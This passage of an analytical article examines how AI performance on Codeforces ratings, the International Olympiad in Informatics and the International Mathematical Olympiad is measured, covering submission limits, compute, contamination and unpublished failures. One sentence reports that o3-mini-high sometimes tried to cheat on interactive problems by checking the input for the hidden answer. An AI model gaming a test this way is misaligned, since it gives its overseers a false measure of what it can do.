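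Using the official judge makes the verdicts reliable but the test hard to repeat. Quan and colleagues published their rating code, but others need their approval to use the submission system. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *AetherCode* that Codeforces bans crawlers from its judging interface and limits how often a user can submit.

### LiveCodeBench Pro: a rating without a contest

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) rated 20 models by a different method. The team, which includes olympiad medalists, collected 584 problems from Codeforces and from university and school competitions. Each model got one attempt per problem and could not run its code first.

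This method needs no simulated contest. It uses only the Codeforces rating of each problem and whether the model solved it. If the problems have ratings $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the model's rating $\hat r$ is approximately the solution of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d_i - \hat r)/400}} = \text{number of problems solved}$$

The left-hand side is the number of problems that a person rated $\hat r$ should solve. (The full method also starts from a guess about the likely rating, which matters little when there are many problems.)

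The rating gives a model no credit for speed. The team criticizes reports that assume "infinite typing speed", which it says adds 200 to 300 points, and CodeElo makes almost the same assumption. But ignoring time also helps the model slightly, because problem ratings depend on how many people solved each problem during the contest, and some of those who failed only ran out of time.

Under this formula, when models face the same problems, their ratings depend only on how many they solve, so a model that solves ten easy problems gets the same rating as one that solves ten hard ones. The team's claim that solving harder problems earns a higher rating even at the same pass rate is therefore true only if the models faced different problems.

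OpenAI's o4-mini-high had the highest rating, 2116, and R1 got 1442. No model solved any of the "hard" problems, those rated above 3000. This 0% adds little to the ratings themselves, though the paper's summary presents it as a sign of how far models were behind expert humans. A person rated 2116 has at most a 0.6% chance of solving such a problem, and even someone rated 2400, where the Codeforces title of Grandmaster begins, has at most a 3% chance.

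Difficulty labels can also mislead. LiveCodeBench Pro labels problems rated up to 2000 "easy", while CodeElo labels those rated 1300 or higher "hard", so a problem rated 1500 gets opposite labels in the two studies.

R1 solved 9.9% of the medium problems, which are rated between 2000 and 3000. A person with R1's rating of 1442 would have less than a 4% chance of solving each one. R1 was therefore better at these problems than a person with the same rating, and it must have lost points on easier ones, of which it solved 56.3%.

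### Strong and weak subjects

Experts labelled the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the techniques required, and the paper gives models a separate rating for each type. o4-mini-high was above grandmaster level in combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a data structure for questions about ranges of numbers). Most models were below 1500 on problems that depend on one original observation, such as game theory problems.

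On interactive problems, o4-mini-high's rating was only about 1500, some 600 points below its overall rating. The set had just 21 such problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop supports the suspicion that OpenAI helped o3 by leaving out a contest with an interactive problem. A related model, o3-mini-high, sometimes tried to cheat on these problems by writing a program that checked whether the input contained the hidden answer. The input does contain it when contestants hack one another's solutions.

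Human contestants did about equally well on different types of problem. The mix of problems in a round can therefore change a model's rating much more than a person's, which may be one reason models' results vary so much between contests.

### How much do attempts and tools add?

OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, with several attempts per problem and a terminal for running programs. LiveCodeBench Pro rated the model at its medium reasoning setting and got 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. It attributed most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to the terminal and other tools, but did not measure a rating with them.

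Tools would certainly help. o3-mini's failed programs often gave wrong answers on the examples in the problem statement, which a model with a terminal could have noticed. But the 400-point difference has two other likely causes. The 2334 rating is for medium reasoning, and the high setting scored 323 points more with a single attempt. OpenAI may also have ranked many candidate programs before submitting any, as it did for o3, where ranking added around 300 points. These effects overlap, so their sizes can't be added together, but tools may explain much less than 400 points.

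### Where did R1's points go?

The ratings by division in LiveCodeBench Pro allow a closer comparison with DeepSeek's figures. The larger gap is in Div. 2, where R1 was rated 1191 in LiveCodeBench Pro and 2029 in DeepSeek's tests, a difference of 838 points. In Div. 1, the ratings were 1319 and 1530. R1's rating was 499 points lower in Div. 1 than in Div. 2 in DeepSeek's tests, but 128 points higher in LiveCodeBench Pro, so harder contests alone are a poor explanation for the lower figure in May.

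Two scoring rules could explain most of the difference between R1's ratings. If DeepSeek assumed instant solutions, R1 would have gained 200 to 300 points by the LiveCodeBench Pro team's estimate. If DeepSeek also allowed ten submissions, R1 might have gained close to another 541 points, as o4-mini did with ten attempts. The combined gain would be about 740 to 840 points. This is a guess, since DeepSeek did not say whether it used either rule and the 541-point gain was measured on another model.

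R1 may also have seen some of the contest problems in training. The evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base as R1. In DeepSeek's test, V3 was rated 1134 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 717, but in LiveCodeBench Pro, V3 was rated 557 and Claude 617. Generous scoring raises every model's rating and would not normally reverse their order, but contest problems leaked into DeepSeek's training data could do so by favoring its models. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with test problems, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. Luck could also explain part of the reversal, because DeepSeek used only ten contests.

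### Order, division and luck

Comparing published figures can't separate these causes, because several conditions change at once. *When Elo Lies* varies one condition at a time. It assembles 37 contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems, and tests five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each of its three experiments uses only eight contests, two from each division.

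The first experiment, on the order of submissions, compared the best case, in which the model submits a correct program first, with the worst, in which it submits all its wrong programs first. The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3-235B in one Div. 2 round. This is an upper limit on the effect of order, and a random order would usually fall between the two cases. The average difference was much smaller. For DeepSeek V3.1, it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. Order is therefore a minor problem for a rating that averages many contests with few attempts, but it can matter a lot in a single contest.

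In the second experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 got a rating of 2070 in Div. 2 and 948 in Div. 4, a gap of 1,122 points. The table compares this with the other two studies. The combined rounds in CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro have their own column.

| Model | Study | Div. 1 | Div. 1 + 2 | Div. 2 | Div. 3 | Div. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | CodeElo | Not tested | 1197 | 1541 | 1906 | 1792 |
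| DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench Pro | 1319 | 1055 | 1191 | 1522 | 1502 |
| o4-mini-high | LiveCodeBench Pro | 2040 | 1840 | 2174 | 2091 | 2052 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | *When Elo Lies* | 1004 | Not tested | 2070 | Not stated | 948 |
| MiniMax-M2 | *When Elo Lies* | 2054 | Not tested | Not stated | Not stated | 1500.5 |
| Kimi K2 | *When Elo Lies* | 2389 | Not tested | Not stated | Not stated | 1500.5 |

Most models in CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro did better in the easier divisions, but the three models from *When Elo Lies* did worst in Div. 4, the easiest. Because the direction of the effect differs between studies, a gap of 1,122 points is not a reliable estimate of how changing divisions affects a rating.

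With two contests per division, one lucky solution can decide the result. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 in Div. 1 with a standard deviation of 1,352, which implies ratings of 3010 in one contest and 1098 in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem of a Div. 1 contest in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

The Div. 4 results have a different weakness. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 have exactly the same average, 1500.5, which suggests that both reached some upper limit. A weak field limits the rating a winner can earn, but that limit should be much higher than 1500. Even in a field of 1,000 people all rated 1000, first place would be worth a rating of about 2200. The 1500.5 may therefore come from how the authors assembled the field or ran the calculation.

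The third experiment ran the same test three times. MiniMax-M2's average over the eight contests was 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. The range was 215 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and only 29 for Kimi K2. If these differences are random and shrink with the square root of the number of contests, MiniMax-M2's range would fall to about 134 points over 54 contests, the number used in CodeElo.

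All these ratings also depend on tests that language models helped to write. The authors had a model invent difficult inputs and ran official solutions to get the right outputs. For problems with several correct answers, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checking programs, and the authors dropped 111 problems that they could not verify. They acknowledge that wrong programs may have passed. A more elaborate automated system built by Wang and colleagues caught 89.9% of a collection of wrong programs, and human experts had to write further tests to catch the rest.

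*When Elo Lies* is right that developers should fix and report the order of submissions, the contests and the number of runs. But its largest figures are for the worst case in a very small test, so they overstate the likely error in a rating based on dozens of contests.

### Equal ratings, unequal percentiles

Two studies may give a model the same rating but different percentiles. The table compares nearly equal ratings from the sources covered so far.

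| Rating | Percentile | Source | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1238 | 72nd | Li and colleagues, 2022 | Users who entered a contest in the previous six months |
| 1238 | Just above the 55th | 123gjweq2, March 2024 | Active users with at least six contests |
| 1243 | 62nd | Quan and colleagues, November 2024 | All rated users |
| 1678 | 93rd | Quan and colleagues, November 2024 | All rated users |
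| 1687 | 90.5th | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | "Competitors", not defined further |
| 1807 | 93rd | OpenAI, 2024 | Active participants |
| 1812 | 96th | Quan and colleagues, November 2024 | All rated users |
| 1820 | 93.4th | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | "Competitors", not defined further |

The gaps at the top arise because the list of all rated users includes people who have stopped competing. The difference between the 93rd and 96th percentiles matters because it means that 7% of one group is ahead of the model, compared with only 4% of the other.

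The pattern is less obvious around a rating of 1240. AlphaCode is at the 72nd percentile among recently active users but only the 62nd among all rated users, although including less active users should raise its percentile. Newcomers are probably part of the reason, since their displayed ratings start artificially low and they make up a larger share of recently active users than of all users. Older accounts did not start at zero, and many of their owners may have left with ratings well above 1240. About 9% of the users in the 2024 list have ratings between 1365 and 1427, which fits this explanation, though other newcomers would also settle near 1400. The lists are also nearly three years apart, so these figures can't separate the effect of the date from that of the population.

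LiveCodeBench Pro's percentiles closely match the 2024 list. LiveCodeBench Pro places R1's rating of 1442 in the top 18%, and Quan and colleagues put a rating of 1437 at the 82nd percentile. The two studies' percentiles can therefore be compared with each other, but not directly with OpenAI's or DeepSeek's.

### When contestants use AI too

All these comparisons assume that a human contestant's rating measures that person's own skill, which was no longer certain by 2024. On 14 September 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first o1 models, *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024) banned Codeforces contestants from giving a problem to an AI system and asking for a solution or for help with a failed program. They may still use AI to translate problem statements and complete minor pieces of code.

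The site looks for cheating mainly by comparing contestants' programs with one another. Users quickly pointed out that a model can write a different program each time. MikeMirzayanov replied that the site had never been able to strictly enforce all its rules in online contests and relied on most participants to be honest.

Cheating of this kind would tend to lower the ratings of AI systems. Take the artificial field of 1,000 people rated 1400, where 100th place corresponds to a rating of 1782. If 50 people who would have finished below a system in 100th place use AI to get ahead of it, the system drops to 150th and its rating falls to about 1701, because the formula still counts those 50 as 1400-rated contestants. After several contests the cheaters' ratings would rise and correct part of the error, while honest contestants would end up with lower ratings for the same skill.

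Ratings based on problems would shift in the same direction. When more people use AI to solve a problem, Codeforces calculates a lower rating for that problem, and a model gets less credit for solving it. Percentiles would also fall as more accounts reach high ratings.

It is unclear how large these effects are. In 2024, AtCoder acknowledged in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* that AI use had made ratings less reliable, but gave no figure. ABC is its series for beginners. Later that year, AtCoder announced in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* that for AGC, its hardest series, it planned to set only problems that AI could not solve. By October 2025 this was no longer enough, and *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* extended the restrictions to AGC and banned all use of generative AI except for translating problem statements.

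Efforts to set problems that AI can't solve would also lower models' ratings. LiveCodeBench Pro found that the ratings of three leading models dropped sharply in the most recent contests of its 2025 test. o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. The paper suggests that problem setters may have begun to exploit models' weaknesses to make cheating harder, but also mentions ordinary changes in contest style as a possible cause. A run of rounds with problems that happened not to suit the models could have the same effect.

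Later figures for the same models were also lower. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a copy of the benchmark's leaderboard from mid-2026, lists R1 at 1161, down from 1442 in the original paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1769, down from 1992. If the model versions and settings were the same, either the problems became harder for these models or the scale shifted. The copy is not fully reliable, because it also lists OpenAI's o3 at 1010, more than 1,000 points below o4-mini.

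The best models have improved by far more than such shifts could hide. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads that list with 2887, 771 points above the best result in the 2025 paper, and developers have released stronger models since. On the original LiveCodeBench, a separate and easier test, Vals AI (2026) recorded a top score of 90.5% in September and has since archived the benchmark. The 0% on hard problems and the 1500 rating on interactive ones are results for models from early 2025.

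## The International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 to 2026

Codeforces ratings depend heavily on which contests a developer picks and how it simulates them. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly programming competition for secondary-school students, leaves less room for such choices because it has one set of problems a year and the human contestants' results set the medal cutoffs. Developers can still decide how many programs a system submits and how much computing power it uses. In 2024, increasing the number of submissions alone moved one OpenAI system from the middle of the field to a gold-medal score.

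### How the olympiad awards points

Contestants work alone for five hours on each of two days, with three problems a day. Each problem is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600. Problems are divided into subtasks, which are usually easier versions of the full problem, for example with smaller inputs. A correct but slow program can earn the points for small inputs but not those for large ones.

Under the IOI's 2026 rules, contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, normally no more than one a minute. After each submission, they see its score on every subtask. Their final score for a subtask is the best that any of their submissions achieved. If one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70, although each program earned only 40 in total. Unlike on Codeforces, contestants lose no points for failed submissions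 or for solving a problem later in the contest.

Roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), an Nvidia paper by Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues. A medal therefore reflects a contestant's rank that year, and the score needed to win one depends on the problems. The gold cutoff was about 360 points in 2024, 438.3 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026.

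Olympiad contestants have won places on national teams, so they are a much stronger group than Codeforces users. OpenAI's o1-ioi reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces with its full selection method, but only the 49th at the olympiad.

### One system with 213 points or 362

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad with ten hours for the six problems and 50 submissions for each. It treated every subtask as a separate problem by removing the other subtasks from the statement. The model wrote thousands of programs, and the system chose among them, starting with the hardest subtask, using the same clustering and scoring as on Codeforces. The system also used the olympiad's feedback to stop working on a subtask once it was solved and to discard programs for harder versions that disagreed with the solution.

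The table gives the 2024 scores from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, including a later test of o3.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Full selection method | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation used | 395.64 |

o1-ioi scored 213 points, more than 49% of contestants. About half of all contestants win medals, so this was close to the bronze line. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored two points above the gold line. No contestant could have made that many submissions even without the limit of 50, because 10,000 submissions at one a minute take almost seven days.

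The scoring rules explain why extra submissions help so much. Suppose a subtask is worth 20 points and one program in a thousand solves it. If the programs succeed independently, *N* random submissions earn on average

$$20\left(1 - 0.999^{N}\right)$$

points, which is about 1 for 50 submissions and almost exactly 20 for 10,000. The same thing happens on every subtask, and a different program can supply the points each time. A system that never finds a full solution can still collect the easier parts. The limit forces a contestant to work out which programs are good before submitting them. Without it, the olympiad's grader does that work.

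The score of 362.14 is therefore close to what o1-ioi could have scored with perfect selection, since a perfect method would need only a few submissions per problem. OpenAI's method scored 57 points more than random selection, out of a possible gain of 206. The comparison is approximate because the paper gives the number of candidates as 10,000 per subtask in one place and 10,000 per problem in another.

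Some of the points came from single programs rather than from combining many partial solutions. One program earned all 100 points for the problem Nile, and another earned 79.64 for Message. These two programs account for about half of the 362.14 points, though the system still had to find them among thousands of others.

The right score to compare with contestants' scores is 213. The higher score matters to a user who has a complete set of tests and can try every program. OpenAI published both scores and stated that the higher one came from a relaxed limit, but saying "gold medal" without mentioning the relaxed limit would misdescribe how o1-ioi did at the olympiad.

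### What "the same conditions" covers

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, which scored 395.64 within the limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the full statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. Selecting programs this way required no clustering and no separate work on subtasks. According to OpenAI's description, it also didn't use feedback from earlier submissions, although contestants can use that feedback freely.

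This is much better evidence of gold-level ability than o1-ioi's 362.14, but the test was retrospective. OpenAI reports that the model's training data ended before the olympiad and that a search of the data found none of the problems. The paper doesn't state how long o3 took, or whether OpenAI chose its selection rule before seeing the scores. With only six problems, trying several rules and keeping the best could add many points. The 2724 Codeforces rating also belongs to an earlier version of o3 than the one tested here.

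OpenAI wrote that o1-ioi competed live "under the same conditions as human contestants". A member of the olympiad's technical committee hosted a portal for its submissions. In its paper, OpenAI listed the time, problems and submission limit as conditions, but not the hardware. A contestant has one workstation, while OpenAI did not report how many processors o1-ioi used.

OpenAI's engineers also tuned the selection method on problems from earlier olympiads. That seems fair, since contestants practise on old problems too. The computing power is harder to compare with anything a contestant has.

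### OpenAI's sixth place in 2025

At the 2025 olympiad in Bolivia, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 contestants. *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, in The Decoder, reported that OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu announced the result and said the system had beaten all the other AI entrants. The system had the same five-hour sessions and 50 submissions as the contestants. This time OpenAI combined several general models instead of training one for the olympiad.

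Sixth place corresponds to about the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier. Both entries kept to the submission limit, so extra submissions can't explain the improvement. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper on the physics olympiad, lists two AI results for the 2025 informatics problems, 74.4% and 88.9%. The higher score, about 533 points, is probably OpenAI's. The lower score, about 446 points, is also above the gold line, so systems almost 90 points apart could both be described as gold-level.

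OpenAI competed in the online track, where nobody checked for human help. According to the minutes of the IOI's International Committee (IOI, 2025), staff could verify that an on-site system had no internet access and no meaningful human assistance, but online entries relied on an honour system. The committee therefore wanted online entrants to state publicly that nobody had verified or supervised them in this respect. Companies also had to wait a week after the closing ceremony before publishing, to avoid distracting from the contestants.

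According to the IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), one company took part on site and four remotely. The olympiad's scientific committee preferred future entries to be on site, with companies bringing their own hardware and the IOI enforcing the limits. This would settle whether entries had human help and would limit computing power to what a company can bring to the venue.

The same minutes include thanks to OpenAI as a new sponsor. AI companies also paid the IOI substantial sums for the competition under private agreements. This funding is a weak reason to doubt the score, because an automatic grader leaves little room for favouring a sponsor. But the IOI had a financial interest in the companies taking part, and it also approved their announcements.

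### Nvidia's small model reaches gold

Ficek and colleagues show how much training, extra attempts and feedback each contribute to a medal. They started with a small Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. It scored 130 points on the 2025 problems with one program per problem.

The team then trained the model on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a DeepSeek model, which raised the score to 280. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for programs that passed every test, raised the score to 291. Both scores are far below the gold-medal cutoff of 438.3.

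A procedure called GenCorrect supplied the rest. It runs in five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. The system discards those that don't compile and picks ten that differ from one another as much as possible. It judges this by the text of the programs, without testing whether they are right.
3. It submits the ten and receives their scores on each subtask.
4. In the next round, the model sees those scores and a few of the earlier programs, and tries to solve a subtask that still lacks points.

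Five rounds of ten submissions use all 50 that the olympiad allows. The table compares the small model with a larger, 550-billion-parameter model that the team also trained. The scores are averages over repeated runs on the 2025 problems.

| Stage | Submissions per problem | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the team's training | 1 | 130 | 273 |
| After training | 1 | 291 | 304 |
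| After training, no selection | 200 | 461 | 505 |
| GenCorrect, first round | 10 | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds | 50 | 468 | 502 |

The row with 200 submissions resembles o1-ioi's result in 2024. The small model would have won gold by submitting everything it wrote, but the rules don't allow that. When the system had to pick ten programs from 200, it scored about 100 points less. GenCorrect recovered those points within the submission limit by learning from the scores. Contestants get the same feedback, so using it is legitimate, though no contestant could write 1,000 programs per problem.

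The medal still depends on the exact submission limit. The large model passed the gold threshold in the third round, but the small model passed it only in the fourth. If the olympiad had allowed 30 submissions instead of 50, the small model would on average have missed gold.

Partial credit also matters. On 12 problems from a university contest where a program either passes or fails, GenCorrect raised the small model's average number of solved problems only from 8.6 to 9.4. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model less information than separate scores for each subtask.

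These tests took place about a year after the 2025 olympiad. The team kept the 2025 problems out of its own training data, but the original models and the DeepSeek model that wrote the worked solutions could have been trained on them, a possibility that a live test would rule out.

### The 2026 olympiad in Tashkent

The team ran the large model during the August 2026 olympiad, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 points, above the gold medal cutoff of 361.12. The best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier case in which an AI system outscored every contestant on an IOI problem set.

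The score is almost the same as the 533 points that probably gave OpenAI sixth place in 2025. The 2026 problems were harder for the contestants, so a similar total represented a stronger result. Scores from different years are a poor measure of progress unless they are reported with a rank or a medal cutoff.

The team had retrained the model for the event and prepared it to write as many programs as possible. They stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast but less accurate. On the 2025 problems, the score for a single program fell from about 356 points to 317. The team accepted this loss because the extra speed allowed more attempts. The system could write 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, then rank the programs from the last round by running them on invented inputs.

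This test answers several objections to earlier results. The problems could not have leaked into the training data, which Codeforces users suspected had happened with AlphaCode 2. The submission times were real, whereas AlphaCode's were simulated. The team had one attempt at one well-known event, so it could not pick favourable contests or average its result with a better second run. It also kept to 50 submissions on the olympiad's own platform, without internet access.

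Ficek and colleagues describe the run as unofficial and unsupervised, so readers still have to take the team's word that nobody intervened. An unsupervised team can also wait to see its score before deciding whether to announce that it took part.

First place is less certain than gold. After the olympiad, the team ran its standard version of GenCorrect five times on the 2026 problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest would have finished behind Xu, but all five were more than 130 points above the gold line. The live result lies inside this range, so it doesn't show that the larger final round helped. Xu's score also comes from a single performance and might have been different on another day.

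"The best human score" is also only the best among the olympiad's contestants, not among all programmers. Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026) reports that 386 young programmers from 97 countries competed. They include some of the strongest programmers of their age, but former medallists who have gone on to university can't enter. AI systems have also entered live finals on AtCoder and at the university world championship, where they can be compared with older competitors.

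### How much does parallel computing matter?

The system used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors at once. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a whole system with people under the same time and submission limits, but without equal resources.

The system could write up to 1,800 programs for each of the three problems in a five-hour session. At the answer length and speed that the team measured on the 2025 problems, one processor would need roughly 170 hours to write all 5,400. Because the system used parallel computing, the olympiad's time limit restricted it much less than it restricted a person. The system could pursue hundreds of attempts at all three problems at the same time, while a contestant has to decide which problem to work on and which idea to drop.

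As with AlphaCode, the score fairly measures the whole system but gives little information about how often a single answer from the model would be right. Newer models have made this objection less important. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on the problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026 under stricter conditions than the olympiad's. A model can compile its code and run its own tests, but it has no internet access and gets no scores before it finishes. Only one final program counts for each problem, so the model can't collect points for different subtasks from different submissions.

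As of 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on all three years. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 24 minutes and $5.31 per test, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 32 minutes and $6.50. The older problems may have been in their training data, but according to Vals AI, the 2026 problems came out after the models were trained. Both models scored the full 600 points on the 2026 problems, about 100 more than Xu's score, without using hundreds of candidate solutions or 50 submissions.

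Some models with very high Codeforces ratings do much worse on this test. DeepSeek had rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052, but it scored only 51.8% here, or about 311 points out of 600, which is below the gold line in each of the three years. Gemini 3.1 Pro might still win gold at the olympiad, where it could submit 50 programs and learn from their scores. Nvidia's large model scored about the same with a single program in 2025, and GenCorrect raised its score by nearly 200 points.

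## Medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

Software marks every program at the informatics olympiad, but people have to mark the written proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that began in 1959. A medal claimed for an AI system therefore depends on who marked its proofs, as well as on how much time and how many attempts it had. Developers reported a silver-medal score in 2024, gold-medal scores in 2025 and several perfect scores in 2026, and the conditions differed each time.

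### Six proofs and a moving gold line

Each country can send six students. They work alone with pen and paper on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each proof earns up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

*Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes medal rules that aim for about the same shares of medals as at the informatics olympiad, with gold for roughly the top twelfth. The share of golds varies because the IMO doesn't break ties. Dozens of students can have the same score, and the jury has to give gold to all of them or none.

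| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Share | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 58 | 9.5% | 29 |
| 2025 | 630 | 72 | 11.4% | 35 |
| 2026 | 666 | 55 | 8.3% | 29 |

In 2025, the jury set the gold cutoff at 35 points. Forty-six students scored exactly 35, and a cutoff of 36 would have left only 26 golds, about 4% of the field. Two AI systems also scored 35, level with those 46 students and behind 26 others. One point less would have meant silver, but in 2024 or 2026, 34 points would have been well above the gold cutoff.

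### 2024: silver with translators and extra days

Google DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, by combining two systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the answers by the IMO's rules. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in 2024 experts translated the problems into formal languages and translated the proofs back, and that the computation took two to three days.

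Students have nine hours for the whole contest. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a software company's test that also looks back at earlier years, notes that DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. A strict time limit could have left them with as few as 7 points, and a bronze medal required 16. The result was good evidence that a machine could find such proofs, which was new, but weak evidence that it could have won silver within the students' time limit. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medalist, called the result "great work" at the time.

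### 2025: two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025, and DeepMind announced its own on Monday 21 July. Each company's system solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Both systems worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, as *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* and Luong and Lockhart report. Both companies said they had kept to the 4.5-hour sessions. These conditions removed the two largest differences between DeepMind's 2024 test and the students' exam.

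Systems that wrote formal proofs had not caught up. The start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance reached a silver-medal score with four. But the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that these systems still needed specially written versions of the problems and days of computing.

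The two gold-level systems differed in their preparation. DeepMind trained its Gemini model further on proofs and gave it general tips on olympiad problems and access to a collection of good solutions. Luong and Lockhart don't make clear whether Gemini could consult the collection during the test. If it could, it had help that students don't get, since they can't bring notes. The tips are harder to object to. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* points out that students spend vastly more effort preparing for this one contest.

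OpenAI used a more general model. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a three-person team had set out a few months earlier to train it to think for hours at a time. The programmer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI said the model used no tools and had no training specific to the IMO.

Models that the public could use did far worse. The MathArena project, which tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the same six problems. Riehl notes that none of them produced a completely correct solution. Grok 4 got 11.9% of the points, or 5 out of 42. *MathArena* (2025), the project's paper, also covers GPT-5 and reports scores below 40% for every model tested. That is less than 17 points, and a bronze medal required 19. The companies that reported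 gold medals that summer had used unreleased models, and customers could not buy one that performed nearly as well. The companies did not disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap came from better models and how much from using more computing power on each problem.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the golds gave little evidence of progress either. By its estimate, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A test with only six problems can easily miss the range of difficulty in which systems are improving. If the jury had picked two very hard problems instead of one, the same systems might have scored 28, although the gold cutoff would presumably have dropped too.

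### Tao's altered olympiads

Tao wrote in July 2025 that nobody can say whether AI is able to do a task without saying what resources and help it gets, and how its developers report the results. He asked readers to imagine an IMO team leader who leaves the problems alone but changes the format:

- The students get several days for each problem. Alternatively, they get the usual four and a half hours, but inside a costly time-acceleration machine in which months or years pass for them.
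- The leader rewrites the problems in a form the students find easier.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet.
- All six work on the same problem at once and tell one another about partial progress and dead ends.
- The leader hints at promising approaches, and steps in when a student spends too long on a hopeless one.
- Every student hands in a solution, and the leader submits only the best one.
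- If no solution is good enough, the leader withdraws the team and nobody learns that it took part.

Although the students still write every proof, Tao thought that a team too weak for bronze under normal rules might reach gold under some of these altered rules. He concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with students, or with each other, unless someone other than the entrants has set the test conditions.

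DeepMind's 2024 entry literally used the first two changes. Its 2025 entry came closer to the time machine and the teamwork. Luong and Lockhart write that "parallel thinking" lets Gemini explore several solutions at once and combine them before answering, so a lot of reasoning can fit into four and a half hours. Riehl discussed selecting the best of several solutions, as AlphaCode had done with programs. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only the strongest answer, and she expected human scores to rise too if the rules allowed it.

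The time machine is the hardest of these to rule out, because a time limit does little to restrict parallel computing, as with Nvidia's entry at the informatics olympiad. A limit on total computation would be closer to the students' time limit, but someone would have to decide how much computation is equivalent to one student's work in the exam.

### If failures stay private

The last change on Tao's list can inflate the apparent pass rate. Suppose ten companies each test a system that has a 30% chance of a gold-medal score. On average, three succeed and seven fail. If only the three that succeed publish their results, the apparent pass rate is 100%.

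More generally, let *p* be the share of entrants that succeed and *q* the share of failed entrants that publish anyway. If every success is published, the apparent pass rate is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

With *p* at 30% and *q* at 20%, this is 68%, still more than twice the true rate. The chance that at least one of the ten companies can announce a gold is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, so the headline "AI wins gold" would appear almost every year even though most systems fail. A single company can produce the same effect by privately testing three such systems. If their successes are independent, it has a 66% chance of at least one gold to announce.

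Some failures may have gone unreported, which weakens claims about how reliably AI systems can solve five problems. It doesn't weaken the claim that at least one system did so in 2025, because that depends only on whether its proofs were correct. At least one company, ByteDance, published a score below gold. But companies did not have to register publicly before the contest, and nobody knows how many others tried.

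### Who marked the proofs

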